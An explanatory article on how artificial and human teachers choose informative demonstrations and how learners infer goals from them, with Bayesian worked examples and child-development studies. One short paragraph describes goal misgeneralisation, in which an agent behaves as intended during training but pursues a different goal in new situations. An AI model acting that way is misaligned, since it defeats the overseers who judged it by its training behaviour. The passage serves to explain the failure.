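# Pedagogy and pragmatism in communication between artificial teachers and learners

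## Goals, demonstrations and the problem of ambiguity

In research on artificial agents that teach and learn from one another, *pedagogy* is a teacher's strategy of choosing signals that single out its intended goal. *Pragmatism* is a learner's strategy of inferring more from a signal than which goals it literally fits. A signal is anything the teacher does to convey a goal. It may be a demonstration, which is a sequence of states and actions that the teacher shows the learner, or an instruction such as "put the red block next to the blue one". Both terms come from cognitive science, where they describe how people teach and how people work out what others mean. Computer scientists borrowed them because robots and programs that learn from examples, like human pupils, often receive signals that fit several goals.

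A demonstration can be ambiguous even with only three coloured blocks on a table. Suppose the green and red blocks lie together, and the blue block lies some way off. The teacher wants to convey one of two goals: goal A is "blue beside green" and goal B is "all three together". In demonstration 1, the teacher moves the blue block to the pair and puts it beside the green one. This satisfies both goals, because all three blocks are now together. In demonstration 2, the teacher moves the green block beside the blue one. This satisfies only goal A, because the red block stays behind.

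The example follows Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, who use the term *goal ambiguity* for the situation in which one demonstration is consistent with two or more goals. Their own list of ambiguous cases includes stacks as well. If green and red start side by side and the teacher sets blue on top of green, an observer cannot tell whether red was meant to stay alongside or to end up further away. (Instructions have a counterpart, referential ambiguity, in which a description such as "the blue block" fits more than one object.)

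### Agents, policies and goals

An *agent* is a robot or program that acts in some environment. The *state* is its situation at a given moment. In the blocks example, that means the positions of the blocks and of the gripper that moves them. After each *action*, such as shifting the gripper to the left or closing it, the agent receives a new state and a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reinforcement learning* methods improve the policy by trial and error, so that the agent collects more reward over time. Akakzia (2022), in *Teaching Predicate-based Autotelic Agents*, traces the idea to Edward Thorndike's experiments of 1898, in which cats escaped from puzzle boxes faster over successive trials.

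In standard reinforcement learning, one reward function defines one task. An agent that receives a reward of 1 when the blue block touches the green one, and 0 otherwise, learns only to make them touch. Training a separate policy for every goal requires fixing the number of goals in advance, and nothing the agent learns about one goal helps it with another. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning avoids both drawbacks by training a single policy that takes the goal as an extra input. This policy, written π(a | s, g), gives the probability of action a in state s when the agent is pursuing goal g. With the blocks in their starting positions, the agent might reach for either the blue or the green block when g is A, but only for the blue one when g is B.

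Akakzia distinguishes the *desired* goal, which the agent is trying to reach, from the *achieved* goal, which is whatever its actions bring about. Goal ambiguity arises because the two can differ. For example, an agent that desires A and performs demonstration 1 also achieves B. The learner sees where the blocks come to rest but not which goal the agent desired.

### Why copying is not enough

Learning from demonstration avoids some of the difficulties of reinforcement learning, where reward functions are hard to design and a robot that explores by trial and error can break things. It is often easier for an expert to show the behaviour. In the simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, the learner treats the expert's recorded action in each state as correct and fits a policy that reproduces it.

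Small errors in cloning accumulate as the learner acts and lead it into states the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow, a well-known weakness that is separate from ambiguity (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). One remedy is to let the learner act, ask the expert what it should have done in the states it reached, and retrain it on the original demonstrations plus the expert's answers.

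Ambiguity is a different problem, and it remains even when a learner can reproduce demonstration 1 flawlessly. Suppose the next day the green block is at the left end of the table, the blue block is in the middle, and the red block is at the right end. The learner should put blue beside green and leave red alone if the goal is A, but gather all three if the goal is B. Repeating the recorded movement exactly may drop the blue block on bare table. A more abstract copy ("take blue to where green is") succeeds under A and fails under B, and nothing in demonstration 1 indicates whether that is the right abstraction. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) make the general point in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* that a demonstration shows what a person did in one scene but does not directly show why, and that the same actions might serve many different tasks.

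*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes goals that lead an agent to behave the same way during training and differently only in new situations. An agent trained under such conditions may keep all its competence but use it to pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

The main alternative to cloning is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the learner infers from the demonstrations what reward the expert was pursuing, then plans its own actions. The demonstrations are still ambiguous, because several reward functions can lead to the same optimal behaviour, as Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner can choose among them by a fixed criterion, keep a probability for each, or ask for more information. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) works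 out which features of a task the demonstrations left underspecified, explains its uncertainty in ordinary language, and requests further demonstrations aimed at those features. Pedagogy and pragmatism are instead ways to get more information from each signal, through how the teacher chooses it and how the learner interprets it.

### Two kinds of teacher and two kinds of learner

A *naive teacher* performs the task, or picks any valid instruction, without considering how the learner will interpret the signal. When its goal is A, it has no reason to prefer demonstration 2 to demonstration 1. A *pedagogical teacher* chooses signals from which the learner can infer the intended goal, so it moves the green block when its goal is A. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) draw the same contrast with a cook in *Showing versus Doing*. Someone making a chicken dinner handles the raw meat with reasonable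 care, but someone showing a novice how to cook chicken deliberately washes their hands where the novice can see.

A *literal learner* infers the goal as if the signal came from an agent simply pursuing it. The term *pragmatic learner* has two meanings. In the cognitive models, a pragmatic learner assumes that the teacher chose the signal in order to inform. On seeing demonstration 1, it can reason that a teacher with goal A would have moved the green block, and so favour B more strongly. In the reinforcement learning experiments of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, the pragmatic learner has no model of the teacher. It earns extra reward during training whenever it can infer its own goal from its own behaviour, which is meant to make it better at inferring the teacher's goal. The literal learner in those experiments does not get this added training. Evidence that one kind of pragmatism works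 therefore does not necessarily support the other.

### Inferring a goal with Bayes' rule

All of these agents can draw on the same piece of probability theory. Write a demonstration d as its sequence of states and actions, (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ). The learner begins with a *prior* P(g), the probability it gives to each goal before seeing anything. It then needs the *likelihood* P(d | g), the probability that an agent pursuing g would have produced this demonstration. Bayes' rule combines them:

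P(g | d) = P(g) P(d | g) / Σ P(g′) P(d | g′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every candidate goal g′ and makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

The likelihood is a product over the steps of the demonstration. At each step the agent picks an action with the probability that its policy assigns, and then the environment moves to a new state with some *transition probability*, which depends on the current state and the action:

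P(d | g) = P(s₁) × ∏ π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g) × P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

Only the policy terms contain the goal. Whether a block slips from the gripper depends on the grip and the block, and not on what the agent hopes to build with it. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) makes this independence explicit as an assumption of the goal-conditioned setting. The transition probabilities, and the probability of the starting state, therefore appear as the same factor in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. They cancel, as Bajgar and colleagues show for the parallel case of inferring a reward. What remains is

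P(g | d) ∝ P(g) × ∏ π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In words, the probability of a goal given a demonstration is proportional to its prior times the product of the policy's action probabilities. This is *Bayesian goal inference*. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues reach the same formula by a shorter road: their environment is deterministic, so every transition probability equals 1. The cancellation shows that the formula does not need that restriction. If the gripper held on to a block only nine times in ten, a factor of 0.9 would multiply the likelihood of every goal alike and change nothing.

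So a learner can infer goals without knowing the physics of its environment, provided it has a policy that gives action probabilities for each candidate goal. In ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the learner may have to solve a new planning problem for every reward it considers, perhaps thousands of times. A goal-conditioned agent already has one policy covering all its goals, so it only has to look up how probable the observed actions are under each. The method compares goals one by one, so, as Caselles-Dupré and colleagues concede, it would not be straightforward to apply to an infinite set of them.

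Their learner also cannot inspect the teacher's policy, so it uses its own in the formula instead. The inference is therefore only as good as the resemblance between the two policies. A beginner whose actions are equally random whatever its goal will judge any given demonstration to be as likely under A as under B, so its probabilities will not move from the prior. The model of Ho and colleagues avoids this problem because it assumes an observer who can work out how a competent agent would act for each reward. The agent's randomness is adjustable, from always taking the best action to choosing at random.

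### What a literal learner concludes from the blocks

Suppose that an agent pursuing A shows each demonstration half the time, that an agent pursuing B always shows demonstration 1, and that the learner starts with a prior of 1/2 for each goal. The agents differ only in which block they reach for first. An agent pursuing A reaches for blue with probability 1/2, and an agent pursuing B does so with probability 1. If every later action has probability 1 under both goals, then the probability of the whole of demonstration 1, which is the product of its action probabilities, is also 1/2 under A and 1 under B.

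After demonstration 1, goal A scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and goal B scores 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. Dividing each by their total of 3/4 gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3. After demonstration 2, A again scores 1/4, while B scores zero, so the learner is certain of A.

| What the learner sees | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
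| Demonstration 1 (blue moves to the pair) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Demonstration 2 (green moves to blue) | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Demonstration 1 satisfies both goals equally well, but it favours B because B leaves the agent only one way to act, while A leaves it two. When a goal permits fewer demonstrations, each is more probable under that goal, and so is stronger evidence for it. Zandonati and colleagues rely on a similar effect in their robot. A person whose task was only to get a mug onto a coaster would be unlikely to keep it upright throughout by coincidence, so doing so counts as evidence that keeping the mug upright was part of the task.

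These probabilities depend on the assumptions. With a prior of 2/3 for A, each goal has a probability of 1/2 after demonstration 1. The certainty after demonstration 2 also depends on assuming that the agent never errs. If an agent pursuing B moved the green block by mistake one time in twenty, the probability of A after demonstration 2 would be about 0.91.

If a naive teacher pursues each goal equally often and this literal learner always picks the more probable goal, the learner is right whenever the goal is B and half the time when the goal is A, for an accuracy of 3/4. (If it instead guesses at random according to its probabilities, which Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also allow, its accuracy falls to 2/3.) The learner that picks the more probable goal makes mistakes only when the teacher's goal is to put blue beside green and the teacher happens to pick up the blue block. A teacher that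 picked up the green block instead would eliminate these mistakes without any change in the learner.

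## How children learn from people who teach them

Children face the ambiguity of the blocks example every day. A mother who twists the lid off a jar might be showing her son how jars open or might just want a pickle, and the movement looks much the same either way. Developmental psychologists have two main accounts of how children learn so much from these moments. According to Gergely Csibra and György Gergely's account, *natural pedagogy*, infants treat eye contact and being spoken to as signs that general knowledge is about to follow. According to Hyowon Gweon's account, *inferential social learning*, children reason about why someone chose to show them particular evidence.

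### Cues that announce a lesson

A single observation concerns one object at one time and place, but learning from it means applying it elsewhere. Csibra and Gergely argue in *Natural pedagogy* (2009) that communication lets children generalize without a long series of examples. Someone who shows a child how to open one milk carton, for instance, teaches the child how to open cartons of that kind. They speculate that this form of communication evolved when human toolmaking became too complicated for a novice to understand by watching.

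The short cut depends on *ostensive cues*, which mark an action as communication and show who it is meant for. The most obvious cue is eye contact, and others include the high, sing-song speech adults use with babies and responses timed to the baby's behaviour. Csibra and Gergely propose that infants come prepared to attend to these cues, to expect the adult to then refer to something, and to assume that what they learn about it applies beyond the present situation. This last assumption most clearly separates their theory from others.

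One experiment they cite in its support tested what nine-month-olds remember about an object. An actor either reached for the object or pointed at it while communicating with the infant. A screen then hid it for five seconds. Infants who had seen the actor reach noticed if the object had moved but not if a different one had replaced it. Those who had seen the actor point noticed a replacement but not a move. An object's appearance helps infants recognise others of its kind, whereas its position is temporary, so the pointing seems to have directed them to the more general information.

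In another of their examples, children behave much like the pragmatic learner in the cognitive models. An adult makes a toy mouse hop across a table into a toy house. Toddlers who copy her tend to put the mouse in the house and ignore the hopping. If she first tells them that the mouse lives in the house, they copy the hopping more often. Csibra and Gergely's explanation is that the child does not expect her to demonstrate what she has just said, and so takes the hopping to be the new information.

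### Reasoning about the choice of evidence

In her review *Inferential social learning* (2021), Gweon treats both learning from others and teaching them as probabilistic inference, guided by an intuitive understanding of how people think, plan and act. She rejects the view that social learning is copying and trusting. An earlier version, *Cognitive foundations of distinctively human social learning and teaching*, describes these inferences as domain-general, meaning that children also use this kind of reasoning for other problems.

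The behavior of the toddlers with the mouse fits this account as well as it fits natural pedagogy, since they seem to be working out why the adult bothered with the demonstration. Csibra and Gergely think eye contact itself leads the infant to expect general knowledge. On an inferential account, eye contact is one clue that a helpful person chose what to show, and other evidence can outweigh it. The accounts also differ over origins, because Csibra and Gergely believe that evolution equipped infants specifically for being taught. An infant could start out with a few inborn preferences and learn to reason about teachers later.

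### Looking in the wrong place

Some of the most disputed evidence for natural pedagogy concerns the "A-not-B error". An adult hides a toy under one cup several times and lets a ten-month-old retrieve it each time. She then hides it under a second cup while the infant watches, but the infant usually still reaches for the first. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who made the error famous, thought that infants did not yet understand that objects continue to exist when out of sight. Later explanations mostly involved weak memory or trouble suppressing a practised reach.

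József Topál, Gergely, Csibra and colleagues suspected in 2008 that the experimenters were partly causing the infants' mistake. The adult usually makes eye contact and chats while hiding the toy, so an infant who takes this for a lesson might conclude that toys of this kind belong under the first cup. *Another look at a mistake babies make* (Jarrett, 2008) describes how they tested this with three groups of ten-month-olds. With the first group, the adult communicated as usual. With the second, she sat at right angles to the infant and didn't make eye contact or talk. With the third, she stayed behind a curtain.

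The errors fell sharply without the communication. The team also ran the procedure with dogs, whose errors fell without it too (*Differential sensitivity to human communication in dogs, wolves, and human infants*, 2009).

| How the adult hid the toy | Infants' errors (share of trials) | Infants who searched correctly | Dogs' errors (share of trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With eye contact and talk | 81% | 14% | 75% |
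| Turned away, silent | 48% | 57% | 39% |
| Behind a curtain | 41% | 64% | 17% |

The results with dogs complicate the interpretation. Topál's team concluded from further comparisons that communicative signals serve different functions for dogs and infants. If so, a drop in errors when the adult stops communicating does not by itself show that the infants had been learning a rule about where toys belong.

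Spencer, Dineva and Smith (2009), in *Comment on "Infants' Perseverative Search Errors Are Induced by Pragmatic Misinterpretation"*, explained the errors without appealing to teaching. They suggested that infants register the hiding place more weakly while they are engaged with a sociable adult. In an existing model of attention, memory and reaching, they gave the sight of the hiding a strength of 4 when the adult communicated, 7 when she turned away and 8 when she was behind the curtain. The simulated infants made much the same errors as the real ones. Because Spencer and colleagues set the strength separately for each condition, the simulation shows that weak registration could produce the errors, but not that it does. They also cite the experiment with the reaching and pointing actor, in which infants lost track of an object's position when the adult was communicating, but that result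 fits both explanations.

The original team replied in *Response to comment on "Infants' Perseverative Search Errors"* (Topal, Toth and colleagues, 2009) that the two theories predict different behaviour in certain situations and that the rival model is therefore not a viable alternative.

Vorms, in *Natural pedagogy and A-not-B tasks*, raises a more conceptual worry about what the infants are supposed to have generalised. The adult demonstrates hiding while the infant's task is searching, so the infant is not simply repeating what it saw. The lesson might be about where a kind of object belongs or about what to do with it. Vorms relays Gergely's answer that the object clearly matters, because the adult first holds it up and draws attention to it, and infants make far fewer errors if she switches to a different object before using the second cup. Vorms accepts the evidence but still thinks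 the theory needs to specify the content of the lesson.

Infants who searched two cups at random would be wrong half the time, which is close to the error rates without communication. Dunn and Bremner (2019), in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, therefore ask whether Topál's infants had become more accurate or had merely been confused by an adult behaving oddly. In their experiment with 48 nine-month-olds, the adult communicated normally and varied only where she looked after hiding the toy in the second place. On the first attempt, 3 of 16 infants searched correctly when she looked straight ahead, 6 of 16 when she looked at the correct place, and 4 of 16 when she looked at the wrong one.

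The results were clearer in the longer record, where infants made an average of 2.75 wrong searches when the adult looked straight ahead but only 1.31 when she looked at the correct place. Infants who found the toy while she was looking at the wrong place also tended to glance up at her, which infants in the standard condition never did after a correct search. Dunn and Bremner suggest that these infants expected an adult to be helpful and were surprised that she had not been. But they doubt that misread communication is the only cause of the error, since most infants got the first search wrong even when she looked at the correct place. A mixture of memory, habit and social cues seems the most likely explanation.

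### Is eye contact special?

Natural pedagogy faces a similar challenge over gaze following. In an earlier experiment by Atsushi Senju and Csibra, six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object after she had made eye contact, but not after a cartoon had appeared over her face. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) thought that anything a person did to catch the infant's attention might work as well. They showed 22 six-month-olds videos of a woman who looked down, did something for about two seconds and then turned to one of two toys.

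The infants followed her gaze if she had first looked at them or shivered with her eyes down, but not if she had done nothing. Nodding gave borderline results. The sample was small and the statistical tests were one-tailed, which makes it easier to find an effect in the expected direction, but infants evidently don't need to feel addressed to follow someone's gaze. Szufnarowska and colleagues call one of the theory's central claims false. Their experiment did not test whether infants generalise more from what they see after eye contact, so it does not count against that part of the theory.

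Heyes (2016) argues more broadly in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy* that children learn to be teachable. She reviews five abilities and finds good evidence that two are inborn: a liking for things that respond to one's own behaviour, and a preference for high-pitched, emotional speech. Neither looks like an adaptation for being taught. Newly hatched quail chicks are also drawn to a call that has answered their own cries, and animal trainers use something like baby talk on dogs and horses. Infants could learn to follow gaze simply because looking where other people look often leads to something interesting.

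Heyes is most sceptical about *rational imitation*, the claim that infants copy an odd action only when the person had some reason to choose it. In the classic 2002 experiment, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching a box with her forehead. They copied the head touch more often if her hands had been free than if she had been holding a blanket around herself. One interpretation is that the infants assumed an adult who could have used her hands must have had a reason to use her head. But when a later team let infants get used to the blanket beforehand, the difference disappeared, which suggests the blanket had distracted them.

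In a 2013 experiment, the difference appeared only when the adult had made eye contact with the infant and called the infant by name, as natural pedagogy predicts. However, the infants she addressed sat across the table from her, while the others watched from the floor two metres away. The infants also copied her only loosely, since just three of the 28 who imitated her touched the box with their foreheads, and ten used their mouths on the first attempt.

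Csibra and Gergely had anticipated part of the argument about culture. Anthropologists often report that traditional societies do little teaching, but Csibra and Gergely found demonstrations, training and feedback in those anthropologists' own observations. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* mentions that Senju and Csibra's result was replicated with infants in Vanuatu, which suggests that the result does not depend entirely on Western parenting. This is only weak evidence against Heyes, though, because infants could learn the value of eye contact in any society where adults look at them before showing them things.

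It is also unclear how much general-purpose learning can explain on its own. Heyes includes reinforcement learning among these general-purpose mechanisms, but *Learning from other minds* (2021) argues that computational models of social learning also need a model of how other people's hidden mental states cause their actions.

### Squeaking balls

*Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010) gives stronger evidence that infants consider how an adult chose her examples. In the first experiment, 30 infants about 15 months old each saw a box with a transparent front. For half of them, the box held 12 blue balls and 4 yellow ones, and for the other half it held 4 blue and 12 yellow. An experimenter took three blue balls from the box, one at a time, and squeezed each so that it squeaked. She then handed the infant a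 yellow ball that made no sound.

Eighty percent of the infants who saw the mostly blue box squeezed the yellow ball, compared with 33% of those who saw the mostly yellow box. The first group squeezed it 2.53 times on average, and the second group 0.87 times. The experimenter had said "Look!" and squeezed the balls in the same way for both groups, so her communicative cues cannot explain the difference.

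The explanation in terms of inference is that three blue balls in a row are unremarkable from a mostly blue box but suspicious from a mostly yellow one. They suggest that the experimenter was picking blue balls on purpose, perhaps because only those squeak. Let β be the fraction of blue balls in the box, n the number of blue balls she draws, and α the infant's prior probability that she picks only from the balls that squeak. If every ball squeaks, picking squeaky ones is no different from picking at random, and she draws n blue balls with probability βⁿ. If only the blue ones squeak, deliberate picking is certain to produce blue balls, while random picking still does so with probability βⁿ. The ratio of the two likelihoods is therefore

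L = βⁿ / (α + (1 − α)βⁿ)

The smaller L is, the more strongly the draws count against yellow balls squeaking. With α at 1/2, L is 0.59 for the mostly blue box and 0.03 for the mostly yellow one. A single blue ball drawn from the mostly yellow box would give an L of 0.4, because one such draw could easily happen by chance. If the infant is sure that the experimenter picks at random, α is 0 and L is 1 for any box, so the draws provide no evidence about whether yellow balls squeak.

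Perhaps infants simply assume that what is true of the commoner colour is true of the rarer one, but not the reverse. To test this, Gweon and colleagues compared one blue ball with three from the same mostly yellow box. In other experiments the experimenter's behaviour made it plain that she was picking at random or selectively. Over the five experiments, infants adjusted how far they generalised broadly as the model predicts, though the researchers call the evidence for finer gradations only suggestive. (Computer scientists later built a version of the task for artificial agents.)

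The model is better at ranking the groups by how much they will squeeze than at predicting how many infants will squeeze. If an infant initially considers the two possibilities equally likely, an L of 0.59 gives only a 37% chance that the yellow ball squeaks, yet 80% of infants tried squeezing it. Gweon and colleagues assumed only that squeezing would rise with L. Since squeezing takes an infant almost no effort, it may be worth trying even when a squeak is unlikely.

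### What a teacher leaves out

When a teacher chooses what to show, a child can also learn from what she leaves out. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that a toy has one function or two, and sees an adult make it squeak. If the adult found the squeak by accident, and would have done so either way, the child learns nothing about a second function. But an adult who knew the toy and wanted to explain it would have shown a second function if there were one, so the child can rule it out. Even if such a teacher forgets the second function one time in five, its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

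*The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) derived this prediction from a Bayesian model of teaching and tested it on 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. The toy was made of plastic pipes and could squeak, light up and play music. It also had a hidden mirror. Children in the taught group heard "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and saw the experimenter make it squeak. In the interrupted group she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In the accidental group she pretended that she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. A baseline group saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

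| Group | Time playing (seconds) | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 119.2 | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 179.6 | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental | 132.7 | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Baseline | 205.7 | 6.15 | not applicable | 1.15 |

The taught children explored less and discovered less than the children in the other groups, which Bonawitz and colleagues pooled for the comparison. Pooling hides differences among those groups. For example, the taught group played for only 13.5 seconds less than the accidental group. Shorter play does not explain the whole effect, because the taught children also tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute alone (3.16, against 3.75 to 4.90 in the other groups).

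The interrupted group is the most useful for comparing the two accounts. These children received the same eye contact, promise of an explanation and demonstration as the taught children. The only difference was that their teacher had an obvious reason for stopping early, and they found nearly twice as many of the other functions as the taught children did. They appear to have considered whether the lesson was complete, which an automatic response to ostensive cues would not explain.

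A second experiment tested the inference without the cues. Children explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, even though nobody had addressed them, but not after overhearing an adult teach another adult. Bonawitz and colleagues reason that a teacher chooses what to show based on what the pupil already knows. Another child probably knows about as much as the listener, so the lesson suits them both, whereas an adult may need to see different things.

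Teaching can therefore limit what children discover even when everything the teacher shows is true. The taught children learned about the squeaker efficiently, but the lesson also led them to neglect the toy's three other functions. Their inference that the toy did nothing else would have helped them if it could only squeak.

### Children as teachers

A child who already knew all four functions could see that the demonstration was accurate but that a newcomer would draw the wrong conclusion because of what the teacher left out. In a talk on social learning, Gweon (2020) argues that children do judge other people by how informative they are, and that they also produce useful evidence for other learners.

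A teacher can adjust a lesson to the pupil without much reasoning about minds. Csibra and Gergely cite adult meerkats, which give their pups dead, disabled or intact scorpions depending on how well the pups can handle prey. Gweon makes a stronger claim about people, that they consider the *expected utility of learning*, which is roughly how much a learner stands to gain from knowing something, given the effort of acquiring it. A child with time to explain only one part of a toy might skip the large red button, which anyone would press, and show the hidden switch that plays music. If the switch did nothing interesting, the button would be the better choice. Sophie Bridgers, Julian Jara-Ettinger and Gweon concluded in 2019 that young children weigh the expected utility of others' learning when they decide what to teach.

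Younger children may be less selective, or selective about other things. One study's title is its finding, *Two-year-old children preferentially transmit simple actions but not pedagogically demonstrated actions*. Children of that age are more likely to pass on an action if it is easy to perform, but an adult's deliberate demonstration does not seem to mark an action as worth passing on.

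## How a pedagogical teacher chooses its signal

A child who shows a newcomer the hidden switch instead of the big red button is choosing evidence for its effect on someone else. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) expressed this kind of choice as a formula in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. Suppose a teacher wants to convey a hypothesis h, such as a goal or the meaning of a word, and has several possible signals. It picks signal d with probability

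P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) is the probability the learner would give to the right hypothesis, h, after seeing the signal d. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours better signals. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random among the signals that are true of h. When α is 1, the teacher is twice as likely to pick a signal that would leave the learner twice as confident in h. As α grows, the teacher comes closer to always picking the best signal.

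Shafto and colleagues prefer the softer rule, which spreads the choice over several good signals, because it works better when the teacher is wrong about the learner. Always picking the best signal would be ideal if the teacher knew exactly which hypotheses the learner was considering and how likely the learner thought each one, but teachers rarely know this. The researchers set α to 1 in all their calculations.

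### Random examples and chosen examples

Most earlier models of learning assumed, often without saying so, that examples are chosen at random. In *weak sampling*, a person picks any object at random and says truthfully whether it belongs to the concept. Someone thinking of cats might point at a desk and say "not a cat". If there are n objects in the room, each is picked with probability 1/n whatever the concept is, so the example only rules out concepts that it contradicts. In *strong sampling*, the person picks at random from the concept's own members, so each cat is picked with probability 1 divided by the number of cats. This probability is higher for smaller concepts, so the example gives the learner some evidence for them, just as demonstration 1 favoured goal B.

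In an example from Ho and colleagues, a good teacher of the even numbers would show 2, 18, 202 rather than 2, 2, 2, because a learner who saw 2, 2, 2 would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2". Neither kind of sampling accounts for this choice, since someone drawing even numbers at random, with repeats allowed, is equally likely to draw either set.

For example, suppose the numbers run from 1 to 202, and the learner considers only "even numbers" and "the number 2", which it thinks equally likely. There are 101 even numbers, so three random draws produce 2, 2, 2 about once in a million times if the concept is "even numbers", and every time if it is "the number 2". The learner therefore gives "even numbers" a probability of about one in a million after seeing {2, 2, 2}, but is certain of it after seeing {2, 18, 202}. A pedagogical teacher of "even numbers" would almost never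 choose {2, 2, 2}, even when α is only 1.

The rule evaluates a set of examples as a whole and ignores their order, so showing 202 before 18 would make no difference to this learner. Psychologists have found that the order of examples can help or hinder people, but Shafto and colleagues presented their examples together and did not model order. The artificial teacher built by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues does not order its lessons either. It picks each goal at random from those the learner has already reached, and is pedagogical only in how it demonstrates that goal.

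### The rule applied to the blocks

In the blocks example, the literal learner gives goal A a probability of 1/3 after demonstration 1 and a probability of 1 after demonstration 2. A teacher with goal A and α = 1 therefore weights the two demonstrations 1/3 and 1, and picks demonstration 2 with probability 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4. If α = 4, the weight of demonstration 1 falls to 1/81, and the probability of picking demonstration 2 rises to 81/82, or about 0.99.

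When the goal is B, the teacher must give demonstration 1, the only one that achieves it. If the two goals come up equally often and the learner always guesses the one that is more probable given the demonstration, the learner's accuracy depends on α as follows.

| α | Probability of demonstration 2 when the goal is A | Literal learner's accuracy over both goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive teacher) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
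| 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Shafto and colleagues work through a similar case in which the learner must identify one of six line segments from two labelled points. Three pairs of points fit the target segment, and a random teacher would show each pair a third of the time. One of these pairs fits no other segment, and the pedagogical teacher shows that pair half the time.

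These calculations stop after one step, in which the teacher chooses its signal for a learner that interprets it literally. In the full model, the learner also considers how the teacher chose the signal, and the teacher takes that into account in turn. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) uses the one-step approach with trained programs. The student first learns from examples picked at random among those that fit the concept, and the teacher then learns to choose examples for that fixed student.

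### When showing is expensive

The rule contains no term for effort, so a slightly clearer demonstration always gets more weight, however long it takes. A simple way to include effort is to multiply each signal's weight by exp(−c), where c is the effort the signal requires. Suppose the green block is awkward to reach, so demonstration 2 takes more steps than demonstration 1. A teacher with goal A becomes less likely to choose demonstration 2 as the extra effort increases.

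| Extra cost of demonstration 2 | Probability of choosing it, α = 1 | Probability of choosing it, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The teacher with an α of 1 starts to prefer the ambiguous demonstration once the extra cost exceeds about 1.1. With an α of 4, it does so once the extra cost exceeds about 4.4.

*Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) reports the same trade-off for artificial teachers that weigh what a learner gains from a demonstration against its cost. When the cost was set low, the best choice for an unknown learner was the demonstration that showed every object in the environment. When it was set high, the teacher chose less informative demonstrations with lower costs. Knowing what the learner already knew was essential at the high setting but made little difference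 at the low one, because the teacher could show everything.

### Teaching games

Shafto and colleagues tested the rule on students and other adults in what they called *teaching games*. Some participants chose examples for an imagined learner, and some drew conclusions from examples that a teacher had supposedly chosen.

In the rectangle game, 18 students saw rectangles on a square board and clicked two points to help someone else work out where each rectangle was. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. The model predicts that inside points should go in opposite corners, where they mark the rectangle's extent, and that outside points should go just beyond its edge, where they rule out larger rectangles. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners, compared with about half expected from random clicking, and 97% of the outside points were in the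 nearest of three bands around the rectangle, compared with about a third.

These 18 students then became learners, along with 26 who had not taught. They saw pairs of marked points, supposedly from a helpful teacher, and drew the rectangle they thought the teacher meant. Both groups tended to draw it with two inside points in its corners and with outside points close to its edge. Another 29 students, who chose their own points and asked whether each was inside, showed neither tendency. This comparison is imperfect because the third group saw different points. When one point was inside and the other outside, only the students who had already taught put the inside point in a corner more often than elsewhere.

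The second game is a cleaner test of the learners. The concept was a type of card with a line on it. The lines were 8 to 22 mm long, most of them near the middle of that range. Twenty-eight students each chose three of the 27 cards to teach someone else the range of lengths. Random draws would mostly give three medium lines, whereas the rule favours one short, one medium and one long. Nearly half the students chose that combination.

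The researchers then showed three cards to each of 84 other people. Some saw cards that a teacher had chosen, and others saw random cards. Within each group, the researchers told some people that a teacher had chosen the cards and told the rest that the cards were random. People who believed that a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of new lines as belonging to the concept, whichever cards they had seen, so the difference must have come from what they were told.

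The third game was about cause and effect. Thirty students saw diagrams of three linked variables and twice chose one to switch on for a learner who could not see the links. Their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or above for all three types of diagram. In one type, variable 1 directly activates both 2 and 3, and the model's top-ranked lesson is to switch on variable 1 twice. A chain from 1 to 2 to 3 would give the same result, but a teacher with a chain in mind would have switched on 2 as well, to show that it activates 3.

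In this game too, learners did better if they had taught first. Across the rectangle and cause-and-effect games, students who had taught showed all seven effects that the model predicts for learners, while those who had only been learners showed four. Shafto and colleagues suggest that reasoning about a teacher who is reasoning about you is difficult, and that people who have just taught can instead remember which examples they would have used. The games therefore support the rule more strongly as a description of teachers than of learners.

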